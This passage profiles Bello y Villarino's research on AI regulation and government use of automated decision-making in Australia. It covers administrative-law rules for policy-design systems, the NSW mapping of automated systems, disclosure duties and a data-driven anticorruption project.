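He thought Australia should sign. In the Lowy Institute article, he acknowledged that waiting would keep its options open, but found it "hard to see any serious argument for delay" if the government wants AI to respect human rights. Signing could also push the government towards stronger limits on its own use of AI.

The earlier United States Studies Centre report sets out five options for domestic regulation without endorsing any of them: do nothing, promote voluntary frameworks such as the American one, favour systems that meet chosen standards, let the states experiment, or pass binding rules. It includes an example that shows the difficulty with standards. If Australia required properly recorded tests, it might exclude a Chinese mining robot that had worked in Africa without such records. That could protect miners from an unsafe machine, or leave them doing dangerous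 work that the robot could have done.

A working paper that APO lists under his name, *What role for standards and assurance in regulating artificial intelligence in Australia?*, considers whether Australia should copy Europe's reliance on standards. One difficulty is that European standards support a binding law and European courts can enforce fundamental rights against governments, while Australia has no national bill of rights. If Australia adopted the standards without the law, people would have less protection against a poor definition of fairness or acceptable risk.

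In September 2024 the Australian government proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. It suggested introducing them through changes to the rules for particular fields, a framework law, or an AI Act for the whole economy. Bello y Villarino saw the proposal as Australia's first attempt to approach the convention's minimum standard. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 instead relied mainly on existing laws. According to the argument he made with Vijeyarasa, that choice is defensible only if the government has checked that those laws can prevent and remedy the harm.

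## How governments should use AI themselves

A public body that uses an automated system still has to follow administrative law, the rules on how officials exercise their powers and how people can challenge the results. In *A Tale of Two Automated States*, Bello y Villarino (2023) asks whether those rules are adequate for AI. He thinks modest additions are enough when a system applies an existing policy to individual people, but that the law needs new principles when a system helps officials choose the policy itself.

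### Systems that apply a policy

An AI system that applies a policy does work officials used to do, such as deciding who qualifies for a benefit. Bello y Villarino compares testing such a system before it is used to the exams that imperial China set for its mandarins, and that Spain and France still set for their civil servants. The government checks that the system is accurate, while the policy itself is supposed to be fair already. Canada, the EU and New South Wales have moved towards such checks, although a badly done check in New South Wales in 2023 had no concrete consequences.

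He would add three things to the law: a procedure for approving AI systems, guidance on when to replace officials with them, and a way to challenge the results. The guidance would have to specify whether a system must outperform the average official or the best ones. He finds such questions hard but familiar, like deciding whether to hand a public service to a private company. Anyone challenging a result should be able to show how their case differs from similar ones, raise facts the system did not account for, and contest how the government approved and monitored the system.

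VioGén, the Spanish police system for rating the risk of repeated violence, currently belongs in this category. If the responsible official accepts a woman's rating, she receives the protection linked to that level of risk. VioGén would become a tool for designing policy if the government combined the data on all the women and used it to divide police surveillance, housing and the monitoring of restraining orders among them. A woman with an accurate rating could then still object to how the government had chosen to share out protection, and rechecking her rating would not resolve that objection.

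### Systems that help choose a policy

Barcelona has been building a "digital twin", a data-driven copy of the city for testing decisions on traffic and planning. According to a press report that Bello y Villarino cites, the city used it to compare Barcelona with and without its *superilles*, groups of blocks with limited traffic. The model showed almost no improvement in air pollution, although reducing it was one of the reasons for creating the *superilles*. Courts usually leave such choices to politicians, but he asks how far they should defer when a reliable system rates another option as better.

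The usual remedies work badly here because there is no human decision to compare with the system's output. A court could still examine how people test the system, set its objectives, and turn its output into policy. For example, the school district in Houston, Texas, used a system to rate teachers and fired those with the lowest ratings. It could have accepted the same ratings and paid for more training instead.

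Setting objectives is the hardest of the three. Bello y Villarino ranks objectives by source, with constitutional rules first, then the priorities of ministers and other superiors, then the choices of the responsible official. A correctly built system follows that order, but his example of a schools policy shows why this can go wrong.

Suppose one option would raise all pupils' results by 10%, and another, at the same cost, would raise advantaged pupils' results by 7% and disadvantaged pupils' by 9%. Every pupil does better under the first option, but a system told to propose only policies that reduce inequality would leave it out, because it helps both groups equally, and recommend the second.

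Invented starting marks of 80 and 60 make the difference easier to see:

| | Advantaged pupils | Disadvantaged pupils | Gap in marks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 60 | 20 | 1.33 |
| First option | 88 | 66 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Second option | 85.6 | 65.4 | 20.2 | 1.31 |

Disadvantaged pupils score 0.6 marks lower under the second option than under the first. With these marks, the second option reduces inequality only if the official measures inequality as a ratio, because the gap in marks grows slightly. An official who had asked for a smaller gap would have seen neither option.

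Bello y Villarino wants the system to show the first option and state clearly that it breaks the rule on inequality. The government could then adopt that option and help disadvantaged pupils through another policy, since "AI systems do not live in a policy vacuum". But a government could also take the larger gains and never fund the other policy.

He does not think officials should be able to relax every objective. If the constitution guarantees free education for all, the system should not propose a plan that excludes the 0.1% of pupils in the most remote places. But he would allow such a plan if the government could meet the guarantee in another way, perhaps with a free home-study course. Officials must therefore decide how strictly to read the constitution before the system produces a plan, and he wants courts to be able to review that decision.

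### His three rules

Bello y Villarino's first rule is that a system's predictions should count in a legal dispute only if they have proved reliable in real conditions for a number of years, though he doesn't say how many. Good results on past data are not enough, because the designers already knew what had happened. Even a long trial can't show what would have happened under a policy the government rejected. If the developer replaces the model during the trial, it is unclear whether the earlier record still counts.

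The second rule lets officials relax objectives, as in the schools example, provided they do so openly.

Under the third, officials who reject the recommendation of a reliable system must give more detailed reasons than the law normally requires. They must also run their preferred policy through the system before adopting it, and normally publish the results with their reasons. Under this rule, Barcelona could keep its *superilles* even if a proven model predicted no cleaner air, but it would have to explain what other benefit justified them.

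This is a sensible compromise between obeying the system and ignoring it, but it depends on honest officials. Bello y Villarino acknowledges in a footnote that an official could keep changing the objectives until the system recommended what they already wanted. His third rule would not catch this, because the official would then be following the recommendation. A log of every run would help, but he asks for systematic records only during testing.

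In *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, Coglianese has more confidence in existing law, at least in the United States. An official who fines a company for storing food at the wrong temperature must show that the thermometer is accurate but does not have to explain how it works. He argues that an agency can similarly justify an AI system by disclosing its objective, describing in general terms how it works, and showing that it does at least as well as the current process. The Supreme Court has told judges to defer to agencies on highly technical questions. Coglianese expects this approach to cover systems that help write rules as well as those that decide individual claims.

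Bello y Villarino and Coglianese agree that governments should validate their AI systems and state the objectives. But Coglianese's test requires an existing process to compare a system with. This works for disability claims, since officials and a system can decide the same claims, but not for a Barcelona traffic plan, since the city cannot try two plans at once under the same conditions. American deference also mainly protects an agency that relies on its model, while Bello y Villarino's hardest case is a politician who overrules one. His argument for new principles is therefore stronger for policy design than Coglianese's general optimism suggests.

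Coglianese points out that a system can make accurate and lawful decisions about individuals and still leave people with nobody to listen to them, a problem that Bello y Villarino's additions do not solve. Coglianese thinks agencies should offer human contact when a decision seriously affects someone's well-being, as a VioGén rating does.

### What New South Wales was using

When the chapter appeared in November 2023, Bello y Villarino was already helping to find out which automated decision-making systems the New South Wales (NSW) public sector had. The NSW Ombudsman, an independent watchdog over public bodies, had commissioned researchers from ADM+S to do the work. Bello y Villarino was principal investigator, led the search of public documents and worked on the case studies. The Ombudsman's report, *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024), describes the project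 as the first comprehensive attempt of its kind in the state and, as far as the office knew, in Australia.

For *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (2024), Weatherall, Henman and colleagues surveyed public bodies, searched what those bodies had published, and produced case studies based on interviews. They defined automated decision-making broadly to include systems that only advise an official, and also asked about systems planned for the next three years.

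| | Contacted | Responded | Had or planned systems | Systems in the survey | Systems on the Ombudsman's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State departments and agencies | 206 | 77 | 46 | 136 | 198 |
| Local councils | 128 | 35 | 14 | 77 | 77 |
| Total | 334 | 112 | 60 | 213 | 275 |

The Ombudsman's list is longer because the office went back to every state department after noticing that some had not replied to the survey and others had given incomplete answers. This time they all responded. The office did not go back to councils, so the councils' figure stayed the same.

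The Ombudsman reports 77 additional systems, which would bring the total to 290, not 275. Agencies had dropped a few planned systems in the meantime, which may explain the difference, but the office does not reconcile the figures.

Weatherall and colleagues call their work "a mapping, not a counting", partly because it is often unclear where one system ends and another begins. A large database with several automated functions could be one entry or many. Some public servants also objected to the automated decision-making label, insisting that it applies only to systems that replace a person.

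Agencies also sometimes listed more systems than the researchers had asked for. The NSW Ombudsman's *Compendium of ADM systems* (2024) includes software that identifies frogs by their calls, although the researchers had excluded systems for studying nature. The office published the agencies' own view of what belonged on the list and warned that some entries would probably not qualify on closer analysis.

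The document search gives another reason not to treat the total as a count. It found 977 possible systems, of which Weatherall and colleagues considered 530 highly relevant, but they could match only 12% to 18% of the systems in the survey to anything in the documents. Each method missed much of what the other found. Some of the documents described old or abandoned projects, and some agencies had never publicised the systems they used.

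Most of the state systems seemed to support officials instead of replacing them. The most common technology was the structured decision tool, which guides a person through questions or steps. Fewer systems were meant for policy design, but one regional council planned a digital twin to compare planning scenarios. Public servants often listed several purposes for one system, and cameras that help manage parking can also help fine drivers. This fits Bello y Villarino's point about VioGén, since a public body can change what a system is for without replacing it.

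The case studies also suggest that the simpler systems are harder to check than he implies. When New South Wales automated birth registration, the designers did not foresee that parents might try to register an offensive name, which the law there prohibits. A journalist found that the system accepted "Methamphetamine Rules". In a follow-up survey of 26 systems, fewer than half had input from lawyers at the design stage. The sample is small, but legal advice is a basic precaution for software that applies the law.

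### What governments now have to disclose

At the time of the study, no specific rule required public bodies in New South Wales to report the automated systems they used. The researchers and the Ombudsman agreed that voluntary reporting would be incomplete. Some officials had told the Ombudsman's office informally that publicity might bring unwanted scrutiny or demands to stop using a system.

Weatherall and colleagues saw good arguments for a public register, which would give auditors a starting point and let small agencies learn from larger ones. But it would cost money and might create false confidence, and people affected by a decision would probably never look at it. They suggested that the amount of detail required should depend on what a system does and whom it affects, whether or not it uses AI. Bello y Villarino also gave evidence to the state parliament's inquiry into AI.

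Disclosure had barely improved by the middle of 2025. The Information and Privacy Commission NSW's *Desktop Review of Documented AI or ADM Use within AIGs and PMPs* (2025) covered 119 public bodies, chosen partly because they showed signs of using AI or automated decisions. Each must publish a guide explaining how its functions affect the public. Only 3% mentioned AI or automated decisions directly in that guide, and none explained there or in their privacy plans how the technology affected people. The state's information law does not expressly require them to mention it, but the commission thinks they should consider doing so.

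The federal government has gone further. From 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to *Transparency in automated decision-making*, by the law firm Hamilton Locke. The duty can cover a system that strongly influences a human decision without making it. Most public bodies in New South Wales follow the state's privacy law instead, so the change has little effect on the systems in the mapping study.

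Federal agencies also have to publish information about how they operate. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) checked the websites of 23 agencies with the power to automate decisions. In *Australian Information Commissioner highlights improved transparency and integrity for government agencies*, the OAIC reports some good practice but says agencies need more guidance, and promises to consult on new guidelines in 2026.

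### Looking for corruption in data

Bello y Villarino's fellowship with the New South Wales anticorruption commission (ICAC) applies his work on AI to corruption, the subject of his doctorate. The Australian Research Council is providing A$488,687 for the project, which aims to use patterns in data to find systemic corruption, the kind that has become part of how an institution works. He has since extended the project to public procurement and to how much risk institutions are willing to accept, the subject of his OECD session in March 2026.

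The project does not appear to have published results yet. The grant register and a professional network give different end dates, so it is unclear when to expect them.

In his 2023 chapter, he imagines a related system that continuously checks officials' decisions and sends an alert when one departs from previous practice or the law. The person affected might receive an automatic appeal, or the official might have to give fuller reasons. Comparing decisions with previous practice could expose a single dishonest official, but it would work poorly against systemic corruption. If a whole office has favoured the same supplier for years, an honest decision will look unusual. The project would need comparisons with other offices or some independent measure of a fair contract.

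False alarms are another difficulty, because most contracts are presumably legitimate. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 contracts are corrupt, and a system flags 90% of the corrupt ones and 5% of the others. It would flag 90 corrupt contracts and 495 legitimate ones, so about 85% of its alerts would be wrong. A stricter setting might flag 60% of the corrupt contracts and 1% of the legitimate ones. Investigators would then have only 99 false alarms, but they would miss 40 corrupt contracts instead of 10. Any anticorruption agency that uses such a system has to make the same choice between false alarms and missed corruption.

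A wrong alert can damage an innocent official's reputation, and a statistical pattern is not proof of wrongdoing. The harm would be smaller if NSW ICAC used the results to decide which institutions' procedures to review. That would also suit its preventive role and the project's focus on systemic corruption.

The data may also be misleading. Past cases include only the corruption that investigators have already found, so a system trained on them may send investigators back to the same places. Dishonest officials can adapt, for example by splitting a large contract into smaller ones that attract less attention. Bello y Villarino's first rule for policy systems would be a good test here too. To pass, the system would have to find new cases that investigators could confirm, not just rediscover old scandals in old data.
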